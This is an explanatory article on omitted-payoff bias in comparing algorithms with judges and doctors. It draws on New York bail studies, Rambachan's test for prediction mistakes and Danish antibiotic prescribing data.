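# Omitted payoff bias in comparing algorithms with human decision-makers

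## How a missing goal makes an algorithm look better

Omitted-payoff bias is the error of comparing two ways of making a decision on only some of the outcomes that matter, when the two also differ on the others. It occurs mostly when researchers compare an algorithm with people. The algorithm predicts one outcome, and the researchers score both sides on that outcome, ignoring whatever else the people were trying to achieve. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) named the error in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail decisions in New York City.

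Police in the United States arrest more than 10 million people a year. Within 24 to 48 hours, an arrested person comes before a judge, who decides where the defendant will wait for trial. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) explain in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that the judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, attach conditions such as a location monitor, require a cash deposit, or refuse release. By law, the judge must base this decision on a prediction of whether the defendant will flee or commit a crime if released, rather than on guilt. New York law emphasizes flight risk, so the relevant outcome there is failure to appear, which means that a released defendant misses a required court date.

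A forecast alone does not settle what to do. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) uses the weather to distinguish decisions that depend on causal knowledge from those that depend on prediction. A policymaker considering a rain dance during a drought has to know whether dancing causes rain. A commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs a forecast but no causal knowledge about rain, since umbrellas have no effect on the weather. The commuter also has to know how bad a soaking would be compared with the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. The paper treats bail as an umbrella problem and assumes that the payoff function (the rule that gives a value to each combination of choice and outcome) is known. That assumption seems harmless for umbrellas, but it is a large one for judges, because court records contain their decisions and not their reasons.

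### Missing outcomes and missing goals

Comparing an algorithm with judges involves two separate obstacles. The first is that some outcomes are missing. Court records show whether a defendant came back only if a judge released them, so nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem*; in machine learning, a "label" is the outcome that a model learns to predict. The outcomes of released defendants who look similar on paper are not an adequate substitute, because the judge may have seen something in the courtroom that is not in the file.

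The same gap appears wherever a decision determines which outcomes are recorded. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered it while advising a company on small loans. Repayment data showed whether the model or the loan officer was right when the model would have refused a loan that the officer approved, but there was no such data when the model would have approved a loan that the officer refused. D'Amour was commenting on a newer method, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, that uses a randomised trial to measure how AI advice changes the accuracy of human decisions. For an algorithm deciding alone, the method gives only upper and lower bounds. When the algorithm is compared with one group of human decision-makers, the distance between those bounds grows in proportion to the share of cases that the humans refused and the algorithm would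 accept.

Kleinberg and colleagues got around the missing outcomes by using differences between judges. Cases in New York City reach judges more or less at random, but the most lenient fifth of judges release nearly 25 percentage points more of their defendants than the strictest fifth. The researchers can therefore start with the people whom lenient judges released, have the algorithm pick the riskiest of them for jail until the release rate falls to that of stricter judges, and compare the results with those of the stricter judges, since every outcome they need is on record. They have to assume that lenient and strict judges are equally good at spotting risk that the files do not show.

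None of this solves the problem of omitted payoffs. Suppose a court could release everyone before trial and record what each person did. Researchers would then know exactly how many failures any release rule, human or algorithmic, would produce. They still would not know whether the judge had been trying only to keep failures low. More outcome data therefore solves the selective labels problem, where outcomes are missing, but does not show which of the judge's goals a comparison has left out.

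### The judge's payoff

Kleinberg and colleagues write the judge's payoff from a single defendant as

−a·y·R − b·(1 − R)

Here y is the defendant's crime risk, a number between 0 and 1, and R is 1 if the judge releases the defendant and 0 if the judge jails them. The loss from a crime is a, and the loss from jailing someone is b. "Crime" stands for whichever failure the law is meant to prevent, which in New York is a failure to appear. A real hearing has several options, but this model has only two.

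The decision rule follows in one step. Releasing the defendant gives a payoff of −a·y, and jailing gives −b. Release is therefore better whenever a·y is smaller than b, that is, whenever

y < b/a

A judge who thinks one crime is as bad as five jailings releases everyone whose risk of committing a crime is below 20%. This threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so two judges with identical forecasts will differ in leniency if they weigh jail against crime differently.

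Under this payoff, a judge who forecasts accurately and applies one threshold to everybody never jails one defendant while releasing a riskier one. If the records show such pairs, the judge must have misjudged somebody's risk. Much of the case for algorithms in court rests on that inference, which is valid so long as the judge cares only about crime and jail.

Now let the judge care about something else. The simplest way to write this down is to add a term v·R to the payoff, where v is the value of releasing this particular defendant over and above the effects on crime and jailing:

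−a·y·R − b·(1 − R) + v·R

Release now gives v − a·y, jail still gives −b, and the rule becomes

y < (b + v)/a

The risk threshold for release now varies by defendant. A judge who estimates every risk correctly may release a defendant with a high v at a risk of 30% and jail one with a v of zero at 20%. To an observer who sees only the risks, the judge appears unable to rank defendants by risk. This makes disagreement between people and a model hard to interpret. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) offers two explanations for such disagreement. The humans may be deciding badly, or they may be deciding well while the model goes wrong because of unrecorded factors, selective labels or omitted payoffs.

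A judge's v can be negative, and it can reflect things that society would rather keep out of court. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), who found that among defendants on the margin between release and jail, Black defendants had lower re-arrest rates than white defendants. That is the pattern one would expect if judges required a lower risk from Black defendants before releasing them, which in the model is a negative v. Anyone adding up payoffs has to specify whether the total is the judge's or the public's, because a term that belongs in one may not belong in the other.

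The size of the bias comes from subtracting one rule's average payoff from the other's. Write R_A for the algorithm's releases and R_J for the judge's, and E for the average over all defendants. Without v, the algorithm's lead is

measured difference = a·(E[y·R_J] − E[y·R_A]) + b·(E[R_A] − E[R_J])

which is the value of the crimes it avoids plus the value of the jailings it avoids. Adding v gives

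true difference = measured difference + E[v·R_A] − E[v·R_J]

A comparison based only on crime and jailing leaves out the last two terms. E[v·R_A] is the omitted value from the algorithm's releases, E[v·R_J] is the omitted value from the judge's releases, and the difference between them is the omitted-payoff bias.

Each of the two terms equals a release rate multiplied by the average v among the people released. The terms cancel, closing the gap, if both rules release the same share of defendants and neither selects on v, so that the people released have the same average v as defendants in general. A v that is the same for every defendant also cancels at equal release rates, since it works like an addition to b. An algorithm that ranks people by risk selects on v whenever v and risk are correlated, even if it has no data about v.

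*Prediction Policy Problems* checked for this bias in a medical setting. It predicted which patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for the elderly, would die between one and twelve months after a hip or knee replacement, and argued that operating on the riskiest of them was futile. But the riskiest patients might also have been in the most pain, and so had the most to gain from surgery. The paper therefore examined records of physical therapy, joint injections and physician visits for joint pain, and found that none of these varied significantly with predicted risk. To the extent that such records capture the benefit of surgery, the riskiest patients did not have more to gain than the others.

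Omitted payoffs are easy to confuse with omitted variables. Omitted-variable bias arises when a regression leaves out a factor that affects the outcome and is correlated with an included factor, so the estimate for the included factor absorbs the effect of the missing one. At a bail hearing, the missing factor might be a brother who has promised to drive the defendant to court, which lowers the risk of failure to appear. The judge sees him, but the algorithm has no record of him. In the bail model, this kind of information is z, and leaving it out can make the forecast of y wrong. The omitted payoff, v, can be missing even when every forecast is right. Suppose the developers add a column to the data for whether a defendant has children. The predictions will improve if parenthood affects risk and stay the same if it doesn't, but either way the algorithm gives no weight to keeping a parent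 at home, because its target is still failure to appear.

### An invented example

In this example, 100 defendants fall into four groups of 25, with risks of failing to appear of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Only the people in the 30% group care for children. We set a to 1, so that everything is in units of one failure to appear, and b to 0.15. The judge and the algorithm both have the true risk for every defendant, so selective labels don't affect the comparison.

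| Risk of failure to appear | Cares for children | Algorithm | Judge | Expected failures if released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no | release | release | 2.5 |
| 20% | no | release | jail | 5 |
| 30% | yes | jail | release | 7.5 |
| 40% | no | jail | jail | 10 |

The judge releases the 10% group and the 30% group, 50 people in total, and can expect 10 failures. The algorithm must also release 50 people, so the harm from jailing the rest is the same for both (50 × 0.15 = 7.5) and b doesn't affect the comparison. It releases the 50 people with the lowest risk and can expect 7.5 failures, 25% fewer than the judge. Someone reporting this result would probably conclude that the judge is bad at assessing risk.

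Suppose now that the judge puts a value of 0.3 on releasing a person who cares for children. The threshold for everyone else is 0.15/1, or 15%, so the judge releases the 10% group and jails the 20% and 40% groups. The threshold for carers is (0.15 + 0.3)/1, or 45%, so the judge releases the 30% group. These are the judge's actual decisions, and none of them is a mistake. The 25 carers add 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 to the judge's total and nothing to that of the algorithm, which released none of them.

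| Value of releasing a carer (v) | Algorithm's total payoff | Judge's total payoff | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | −17.5 | algorithm by 2.5 |
| 0.05 | −15 | −16.25 | algorithm by 1.25 |
| 0.1 | −15 | −15 | neither |
| 0.3 | −15 | −10 | judge by 5 |

Compared with the algorithm's list, the judge's list replaces 25 people who have a 20% risk of missing court with 25 who have a 30% risk, so each replacement adds an expected 0.1 missed court dates. This is the break-even value. If a child's having a parent at home is worth more than 0.1 missed court dates, the judge's list is better. If it is worth 0.05, the algorithm's list is still better, but by half its apparent margin. An omitted goal therefore reverses a comparison only if the two lists differ on it and it is valuable enough.

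A judge can also beat the algorithm without making the best decisions. With v at 0.12, the judge scores −14.5 and the algorithm −15. But the threshold for carers is then only 27%, so by the judge's own values the 30% group should be jailed. Releasing only the 10% group would score −13.75.

The direction of the error does not depend on these numbers. An algorithm that ranks people by their true risk, and releases as many as the judge does, has the fewest failures of any rule at that release rate. A judge who passes over even one low-risk person and releases a higher-risk one to serve another goal will score worse, and the more the judge cares about that goal, the more incompetent the judge will seem.

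### Bail, sentencing and the older comparisons

How much v can matter depends on the decision. Ludwig and Mullainathan contrast bail with sentencing, where the defendant has already been found guilty. The judge there considers the likelihood of another offence, but also the defendant's circumstances, personal culpability and remorse, and society's sense of what the crime deserves. Parole boards weigh much the same things, along with the prisoner's behaviour in prison. Developers nevertheless build similar risk tools for all three decisions, as if a prediction of re-arrest were equally useful in each. The law confines a bail judge to flight and public safety, so a prediction of those risks covers most of what is supposed to count at bail, but only a fraction of what counts at sentencing. Ludwig and Mullainathan think this difference helps explain why so much recent research on algorithms in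 criminal justice deals with bail. Even at bail, though, a judge may think about things the law excludes, such as the defendant's children.

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas since at least the 1950s, in research on "clinical versus statistical prediction", and on average the formulas have predicted better. Omitted payoffs can distort such a comparison when researchers infer an expert's forecast from a decision, but the risk is much smaller when they ask for the forecast itself. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study of the second kind, by Gottfredson (1999). Judges in Essex County, New Jersey, had written down in 1977–78 how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between those forecasts and what the defendants had done was about 0.2. Leniency towards parents, or any other sentencing goal, is unlikely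 to explain such a low correlation, because Gottfredson scored the judges' predictions, not their sentences.

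## Checking the goals that can be measured

New York's judges may have been pursuing goals besides court attendance, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such goals and constraints one at a time. Some of these checks are much stronger than others.

### The study and its main result

The researchers took all arrests in the city from November 2008 to November 2013 and kept the 758,027 cases in which a judge made a release decision. They set aside 203,338 of these for a final check and worked with the rest. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants in the working data, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear.

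The algorithm predicts failure to appear from the current charge, the criminal record (including earlier missed court dates) and the defendant's age. The researchers withheld race from it and had no data on jobs or families. The algorithm uses gradient-boosted decision trees, which sort defendants through a series of yes-or-no questions. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' error. Among the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, judges released 48.5%, and 56.3% of those released missed court.

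The algorithm did better than the judges in the comparison of lenient with stricter judges, which doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done. The stricter judges jailed 13.0 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges did, and had 18.7% fewer failures. If they had jailed people in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction in failures by jailing 6.3 points more, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing 13.0 points more.

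Kleinberg and colleagues tested the assumption that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at spotting unrecorded risk. They trained a model only on defendants whom lenient judges had released, then used it to predict failures among those whom stricter judges had released. If lenient judges were better at spotting this risk, the predictions would have been too low, but they matched the actual failure rates. This test addresses selective labels but not omitted payoffs.

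The main figures come from re-ranking, a simulated policy that releases defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first. At the judges' jailing rate, re-ranking reduces failures to appear by 24.7%, from 11.3% of all defendants to 8.5%. At the judges' rate of failures to appear, it reduces jailing by 41.9%, from 26.4% of defendants to 15.3%. Both figures assume judges would follow the ranking in every case.

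Re-ranking frees some people whom the judges jailed, so here the researchers did have to fill in missing outcomes, using those of released defendants with similar records. To test how wrong this could be, they considered a worst case in which everyone whom the most lenient judges would have jailed would have missed court if released. They report that re-ranking would still reduce failures by 14.4%, or jailing by 18.5%. These percentages don't match the rates printed beside them in the working paper. A failure rate of 10.49%, against 11.34% for the judges, is a fall of only 7.5%, and the jailing rate implies a fall of about 11%. The algorithm still does better than the judges on either set of numbers. But this worst case covers only missing outcomes, and doesn't limit how much a missing goal could matter.

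### What the law lets a judge consider

Kleinberg and colleagues chose to study bail because judges setting it may lawfully pursue only a few goals. New York allowed fewer than most states because it excluded public safety. Measuring failures to appear there therefore captures nearly everything a judge may lawfully consider besides the cost of jail.

Even when a narrow law sets out which goals should count, judges may consider others. Joseph Glancey, president judge of the Philadelphia Municipal Court, remarked in his foreword to the National Institute of Justice's *Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail* (1984) that most judges worry about how dangerous a defendant is but do not admit it openly.

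### Other kinds of crime

Public safety is the obvious unofficial goal that judges in New York might have, and the researchers could measure it because the court data include re-arrests. They also trained separate algorithms to predict each kind of crime. The table shows how re-ranking defendants by each algorithm would change each outcome if the share released stayed the same.

| Algorithm trained to predict | Failure to appear | Any re-arrest | Violent crime | Murder, rape and robbery |
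|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | −24.7% | −11.1% | −15.0% | −13.3% |
| Any re-arrest | −15.0% | −17.7% | −30.9% | −40.9% |
| Violent crime | −2.5% | −9.1% | −43.2% | −57.2% |
| Murder, rape and robbery | −3.4% | −8.4% | −42.8% | −57.3% |

Every entry is a reduction. Even the algorithm trained only on missed court dates would reduce serious violence, because the people most likely to miss court are also more likely than average to be arrested for other crimes.

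This makes it unnecessary to know how judges weigh one crime against another. Write d₁, d₂ and so on for the number of incidents of each kind that the algorithm avoids, and w₁, w₂ and so on for the harm that one incident does. Jailing is equal on both sides, so the algorithm's lead is

w₁·d₁ + w₂·d₂ + w₃·d₃ + …

If every d is positive and no w is negative, the sum is positive unless none of the outcomes matters, in which case it is zero. A judge who cares only about murder and a judge who cares only about attendance would therefore agree that the algorithm did better. They would disagree about which algorithm to use, because the one that does most to prevent murder, rape and robbery gives up most of the improvement in attendance.

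An unmeasured goal, such as keeping parents at home, adds a term w·d to the sum. Its d is unknown and may be negative, and improvements on other goals, however many, don't reveal its sign. The same problem can occur within a measured category. "Violent crime" here covers many different acts, and a judge may especially want to stop a defendant from hurting the same person again. If re-ranking reduced violence overall but increased repeat attacks on the same victim, the table would not show it.

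The simulation's re-arrest figures may also overstate how much crime jailing prevents. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that somebody else may commit the crime that a jailed defendant would have committed. The attendance figures don't have this problem, because only the defendant can miss his or her own court date.

The researchers repeated the exercise with 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban counties. Judges in most of these counties are supposed to consider public safety as well as flight risk, so the algorithm predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. Releasing the same share of defendants as the judges did, but choosing them by predicted risk, reduced the combined rate of these failures by 18.8% and again did better than the judges on every category of crime. New York's unusual law therefore does not explain the result there.

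### Race

An algorithm could reduce failures by jailing more Black and Hispanic defendants. Withholding race from the data doesn't prevent this, because other facts in a criminal record are correlated with race. In New York, the main algorithm would have made the jail population slightly less white than the judges did, so it did a little worse on racial equity.

Kleinberg and colleagues responded by making racial composition a constraint. They ranked defendants by risk within each racial group, then jailed the riskiest in each group until that group made up a set share of the jail population. The first row below describes everyone who came before a judge. All the other rows have the same number of people in jail.

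| Release rule | Black | Hispanic | Black or Hispanic | Change in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants, for comparison | 48.8% | 33.2% | 82.0% | |
| Judges | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% | |
| Algorithm, no constraint | 59.8% | 30.2% | 90.1% | −24.7% |
| Algorithm, same shares as the judges | 57.3% | 31.6% | 88.9% | −24.6% |
| Algorithm, equal release rates | 48.8% | 33.2% | 82.0% | −23.0% |
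| Algorithm, lower of the judges' share and the share of all defendants | 48.8% | 31.6% | 80.4% | −22.7% |

Keeping the jail population's racial makeup the same as under the judges barely changes the reduction in failures. Releasing every racial group at the same rate makes the reduction 1.7 percentage points smaller, and leaves a jail population with a considerably smaller minority share than the judges produced. Constraints like these are useful because researchers can set the level of racial equality they want and measure how much of the reduction remains, without having to assign a value to equality.

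The result depends on choosing a sensible level, though, and the judges' own record is a weak standard. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, found that about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City came from disparate impact, meaning that judges released white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct at different rates. An algorithm that matches the judges on race would keep a disparity of that size. Requiring equal release rates is more demanding, but it too fixes only how many people from each group go to jail, not which members of the group they are or whether they have children. A court that used either rule would also have to consider each defendant's race when deciding whom to jail, which the unconstrained algorithm does not do.

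### Full jails and cash bail

Judges may also release risky people because the jail is full. Suppose a jail is full on Monday and half empty on Tuesday, and the same number of defendants appear each day. The judge releases everyone on Monday, including some who will probably run, and jails half of the defendants on Tuesday. Over the two days, the judge has jailed a quarter of the defendants. An algorithm that is free to choose any quarter of the defendants will jail some of Monday's riskiest, for whom there was no bed, and will look better than the judge for that reason alone.

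Kleinberg and colleagues reran the simulation and required the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as the judges in each quarter, then in each borough, then in each borough in each quarter. Under the tightest rule, the failure rate was 8.6% instead of 8.5%, still about 24% below the judges' rate. This rules out slow changes in jail space and differences between boroughs as the main explanation. It doesn't rule out shortages that last a day or a week, as in the example, because the algorithm could still move jailings from one week to another within the quarter.

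Cash bail raises a similar difficulty. The study treats each decision as release or jail, but judges often set bail, and defendants who can pay it go free. Some of the high-risk defendants who were released may have paid bail that the judge thought they couldn't afford. So the researchers looked separately at defendants whom judges released without requiring bail. The riskiest 1% of this group missed court 59.2% of the time, about the same as the riskiest 1% of everyone released. Misjudging what defendants can afford therefore cannot explain why judges release so many high-risk defendants.

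### Jobs and families

The remaining candidates are harder to check because the researchers' data on defendants recorded neither employment nor family status. The law lets a judge consider a defendant's job or children only as evidence about risk, but a judge may also want to avoid making someone lose a job or leaving a child without a parent. New York judges had some of this information. A local non-profit gave them a release recommendation that took account of whether the defendant had a full-time activity, such as work or school, and whether anyone was expected to come to court in support.

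The published rates show how large such a goal would have to be. Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges jail 264, and re-ranking avoids 28 missed court dates. At the same jailing rate, the algorithm can free at most 264 people whom the judges jailed, and must jail one person whom they released for each. To cancel the gain, each swap would have to do, on average, at least as much harm to other goals as 0.11 missed court dates (28/264). The true threshold is higher, since the judges and the algorithm agree about many of the people they jail. The goal would also have to be fairly common among judges, because the algorithm did better than each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads. Sympathy for working parents could well be that common, but the New York data don't show whether it is strong enough.

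In their 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in an older experiment from Philadelphia. Goldkamp and Gottfredson (1984) randomly chose eight of 16 judges to receive bail guidelines, while the other eight carried on as usual. The experiment ran from January 1981 to March 1982 and covered 1,920 cases. The guidelines were a grid with 15 levels of charge severity and five levels of statistical risk, and each of its 75 cells listed either release without bail or a range of bail amounts. Judges could depart from the guidelines if they gave reasons.

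According to the National Institute of Justice report, 75.8% of the decisions by judges with guidelines fell within the suggested range, compared with 57.1% of the decisions by the other judges. The first figure leaves out one judge who had misunderstood the procedure and deliberately ignored the guidelines. That judge's decisions agreed with the guidelines 59% of the time, and including them lowers the figure to about 74%. The gap between the two groups was widest in cases where the grid suggested cash bail, at 64.8% versus 37.9%.

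The working paper argues that judges who were already making the best decisions by their own standards, which included family and jobs, would have ignored a tool that left those factors out. The judges changed their decisions, so they cannot already have been making the best ones. This is decent evidence that they had something to learn, but poor evidence that they had no other goals. A judge who wants to keep parents at home and is also bad at estimating risk will welcome a better estimate and still favour parents. In the payoff formula, the guidelines changed the judge's y but may have left v unchanged.

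The judges also may not have been responding to predictions at all. The guidelines drew partly on the Philadelphia judges' own past decisions, and a committee of those judges had debated how to rank the charges. The president judge encouraged his colleagues to use the guidelines. Agreement might have risen because the guidelines reminded judges of the court's usual practice, or because following them was easier than writing down a reason for departing from them.

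The published 2018 article is more cautious. It notes in a footnote that release and crime both rose in the Philadelphia experiment, so whether the guidelines improved welfare depends on the relative weight given to each, which is the b/a ratio. The New York simulation avoids this problem by holding one of the two quantities fixed, but in Philadelphia both changed, with opposite effects on welfare.

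### The predicted judge

Another result in the New York study seems to show that judges were simply making mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second algorithm on the same case files to predict the judge's decision instead of the defendant's behavior. This algorithm was given no data on whether anyone came back to court. They then simulated a "predicted judge" who jails people in order of how likely real judges would be to jail them. Psychologists had tried the same idea decades earlier, calling it "judgmental bootstrapping".

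The predicted judge did better than the real ones. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer failures. Jailing the same number in the order given by the predicted judge would have reduced failures by 13.4%. Overall, imitating the judges produced roughly half as much improvement as predicting risk directly. Averaging many judges' opinions might have been enough to produce this improvement, so the researchers also built separate models of seven individual judges, each using only that judge's cases. These models also outperformed the real judges.

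A real judge's decisions differ from the predicted judge's because of something not in the file, such as the defendant's manner in court. The real judges had more failures than the predicted judge, when they should have had fewer if these differences reflected useful information about risk. The researchers conclude that the differences were mostly noise, perhaps due to mood or the defendant's appearance.

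But an unmeasured goal would produce the same result without any noise. In the invented example, a failure to appear has a value of −1, jailing someone −0.15, and releasing a person who cares for children +0.3. Suppose 100 defendants have a 20% risk of missing court and another 100 have a 30% risk. Sixty people in the first group and 40 in the second care for children. The judge knows who they are, but the file doesn't include this information. The judge releases all 100 carers and jails everyone else, and can expect 24 failures to appear, 12 from each group. Each of these decisions is correct by the judge's own values.

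An algorithm trained to predict these decisions learns that the judge releases 60% of the lower-risk group and 40% of the higher-risk group. If it has to release 100 people, it therefore releases the whole lower-risk group, with 20 expected failures. That is 4 fewer than the judge's 24, a reduction of about 17%. But 40 carers whom the judge would have released are now jailed, and 40 people without children are released in their place. This change loses 40 × 0.3 = 12 in payoff and gains 4 from the failures avoided, so the algorithm's decisions are worse than the judge's by 8.

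The experiment with the predicted judge counts against one defence of the judges, that what they see in the courtroom makes them better on average at forecasting who will return to court. It cannot separate noise from a goal that the case file omits, because either one adds failures to appear that a model of the judge's average behaviour avoids. To separate them, researchers need data on the goal itself or assumptions about which features of a case can affect what a judge wants. A later re-analysis of the same New York data used such assumptions.

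## Telling mistaken predictions from different goals

No court will ever record everything a judge cares about. A researcher can instead search for goals that would make the judge's decisions correct, and conclude that the judge misjudged the risks if no such goals exist. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) turned this idea into a statistical test. The test looks for systematic prediction mistakes, which are patterns of choices that no combination of permitted goals and private information could make optimal if the judge's predictions were accurate.

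### How the test works

The researcher first identifies which recorded features of a case, such as the defendant's age, may affect both the judge's goals and predictions. The researcher assumes that the other features, such as earlier missed court dates, can affect only the predictions. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction. The judge may also have any amount of private information from the courtroom, but the researcher assumes that it too can affect only the predictions.

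Now take defendants of the same age. As in the earlier payoff model, the judge releases anyone whose risk is below a threshold, but jailing now counts as a cost only if the defendant would have come back. Let p be the chance that a defendant misses court, c the cost, in the judge's eyes, of releasing someone who does, and k the cost of jailing someone who would have come back. The judge releases the defendant when

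p < k/(c + k)

The researcher lets c and k take any values and differ between young and old defendants, but not between defendants of the same age with different records. Defendants of the same age therefore face the same threshold.

If the judge's predictions are accurate, any group of released defendants, such as those with no record, must miss court at a rate no higher than the threshold, and any group of jailed defendants would have missed court at a rate no lower than it. So among people of the same age, no released group should miss court at a higher rate than any jailed group would have. Rambachan proves that some combination of goals and private information would make every decision optimal if and only if this condition holds.

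Because judges are assigned at random, the results of lenient judges' releases limit how many of a stricter judge's jailed defendants could have missed court. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants of a certain kind, and 9 of the 90 miss court. At most 19 of the 100 would miss court if all were released, counting all 10 who were jailed. A stricter judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, and 6 miss court. At most 13 of the 30 this judge jailed, or 43%, would have missed court. If the same judge releases another group of the same age, and half of them miss court, the judge fails the test. Unlike the 2018 study, this calculation doesn't assume that lenient and strict judges are equally good at spotting unrecorded risk.

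### Why some features must be off limits

Suppose a judge releases people with long records, 40% of whom miss court, and jails people with clean records, only 10% of whom would have. These decisions would be a mistake if the judge applied the same risk threshold to everyone. But if the judge's goals may depend on a defendant's record, both decisions are optimal with a threshold of 50% for long records and 5% for clean ones. If goals may depend on every recorded feature, a researcher can justify almost any set of choices by picking a suitable threshold for each kind of defendant. The exception is when a judge releases the riskier people and jails the safer ones within a single kind.

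Limits on the missing outcomes are just as necessary. If every jailed defendant might have missed court had they been released, the judge might have had perfect foresight. Rambachan points out that both requirements remain even when the researcher has picked the right outcome to measure.

Researchers must use judgement to choose the restriction. Rambachan suggests following earlier research, using legal or social norms about what ought to matter, or trying several restrictions and reporting how the answer changes. Relying on norms is risky because judges may not follow them. If the law forbids a judge to consider a defendant's job but the judge considers it anyway, the researcher may mistake a forbidden goal for a bad prediction.

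### The New York judges again

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) applied the test to the bail records that Kleinberg and colleagues had used. They examined the 25 judges with the most cases, who together decided 243,118. The records contain too many combinations of features to compare one by one, so the researchers trained a model on other judges' cases and used it to sort defendants into ten levels of predicted risk. They ran the test under four assumptions about what could affect a judge's goals.

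| Features that may affect goals | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age (over 25 or not) | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The correction is needed because a few of the 25 judges would probably fail by chance. With the correction, at least 20% of the judges (five of the 25) made systematic mistakes under every assumption. That share rises to at least 64% when the researchers define the outcome as either missing court or being re-arrested, but it is again at least 20% when they treat missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime as separate outcomes.

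The judges who failed mostly seemed to underreact to risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were. Rambachan measures this with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the true odds of missing court are 16 times higher in one group than in another, and a judge acts as if they were 4 times higher, the measure is 4/16, or 0.25. A value below 1 means the judge underreacts. The New York estimates were below 1 wherever they were precise enough to tell. The largest violations all involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk.

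The invented judge who releases only carers, in a court whose files don't mention children, would produce the same pattern without making any mistake. This judge releases some people with a 30% risk and jails others with a 20% risk, which fails the test, and also appears to see no difference in risk between the two groups. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge that family circumstances could mislead the test when they raise both a defendant's risk and the judge's reluctance to jail, or lower both. But the invented judge fails even though carers, whom the judge is more reluctant to jail, are slightly less likely than the others to miss court (24% against 26%). A failed test therefore means either that the judge predicted badly or that the exclusion restriction is wrong.

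### Why 20% and 100% can both be right

The 2018 study found that the algorithm did better than each of the 25 busiest judges, while the later test detects prediction mistakes by between five and eight of 25. Rambachan explains that the 2018 result is evidence of bad prediction only if judges' goals do not vary with the defendant and neither goals nor private information vary from judge to judge. The later test drops these assumptions and counts a mistake only if no permitted explanation is left.

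Different goals account for little of the gap, though. In the first row of the table, no feature of the defendant can affect the judge's goals, yet only 24% of judges fail after the correction. Most of the gap must come from the allowance for private information, the wide limits on missing outcomes and the demand for statistical certainty.

For the same reasons, a judge who passes may still be making mistakes. In the earlier example, at most 43% of the defendants the strict judge jailed would have missed court. Suppose the true figure was 27%, and the judge released another group of the same age who missed court 40% of the time. Jailing the first group while releasing the riskier second group is a mistake, but the judge passes because 40% is below 43%. Sorting defendants into only ten levels of risk can hide further mistakes within each level.

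Rambachan and Ludwig also simulated replacing the judges who failed with a statistical rule. They scored the judges and the rule on missed court dates and unnecessary jailings, using the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the data. The rule usually did better, but it did no better, or did worse, when an unnecessary jailing was weighted between 0.3 and 0.8 times as heavily as a missed court date. A rule that replaced these judges only for the safest and riskiest fifths of defendants never did worse than the judges, and improved the score by up to 20%, according to Rambachan. For defendants of intermediate risk, the judges may have had useful information that the rule lacked.

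### Estimating goals and skill together

Another approach is to estimate each decision-maker's goals and skill from the same data. Ribers and Ullrich (2023), in *Machine predictions and human decisions with variation in payoffs and skill*, did this for Danish doctors treating suspected urinary tract infections. Antibiotics help only if the cause is bacterial, and each prescription encourages resistant bacteria. A laboratory test can show whether the cause is bacterial, but the result takes about three days, so the doctor has to decide whether to prescribe before then. Since the result arrives whatever the doctor decides, there are no selective labels among the tested patients.

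The data cover 36,972 consultations at 175 clinics. Doctors prescribed antibiotics at 39% of the consultations, and 38% of patients had a bacterial infection, but the patients who got antibiotics were often not the infected ones. On average, doctors prescribed at once to 60% of infected patients and 26% of uninfected patients.

In the model, leaving an infected patient untreated until the result arrives lowers the doctor's payoff by 1, and each prescription lowers it by β, the doctor's weight on resistance. The doctor prescribes if the chance of infection is above β. A doctor with a higher β prescribes less to both infected and uninfected patients, whereas a more skilled doctor can treat more of the infected without treating more of the uninfected. The researchers use this difference to separate goals from skill. The average β was 0.43, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across clinics.

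They then simulated four policies. The last column values each by the doctors' own goals, as a share of what perfect diagnosis would gain.

| Policy | All prescriptions | Infected patients treated at once | Prescriptions to uninfected patients | Gain by doctors' own goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An algorithmic rule decides | −8.9% | no change | −22.7% | 7.4% |
| Doctors receive predictions | +3.5% | +8.3% | −3.9% | 11.9% |
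| Doctors receive predictions and put more weight on resistance | −8.1% | no change | −20.6% | 11.4% |
| Doctors put more weight on resistance | −8.1% | −5.7% | −11.8% | −0.1% |

The algorithmic rule reduces prescriptions by 8.9%, partly by imposing a different goal on doctors. When doctors receive predictions and keep their own goals, they prescribe more, because they find more infections worth treating. The number of prescriptions alone therefore can't show how much of the rule's reduction comes from better prediction. Judged by the doctors' own goals, a sizeable share of clinics would be worse off under the rule.

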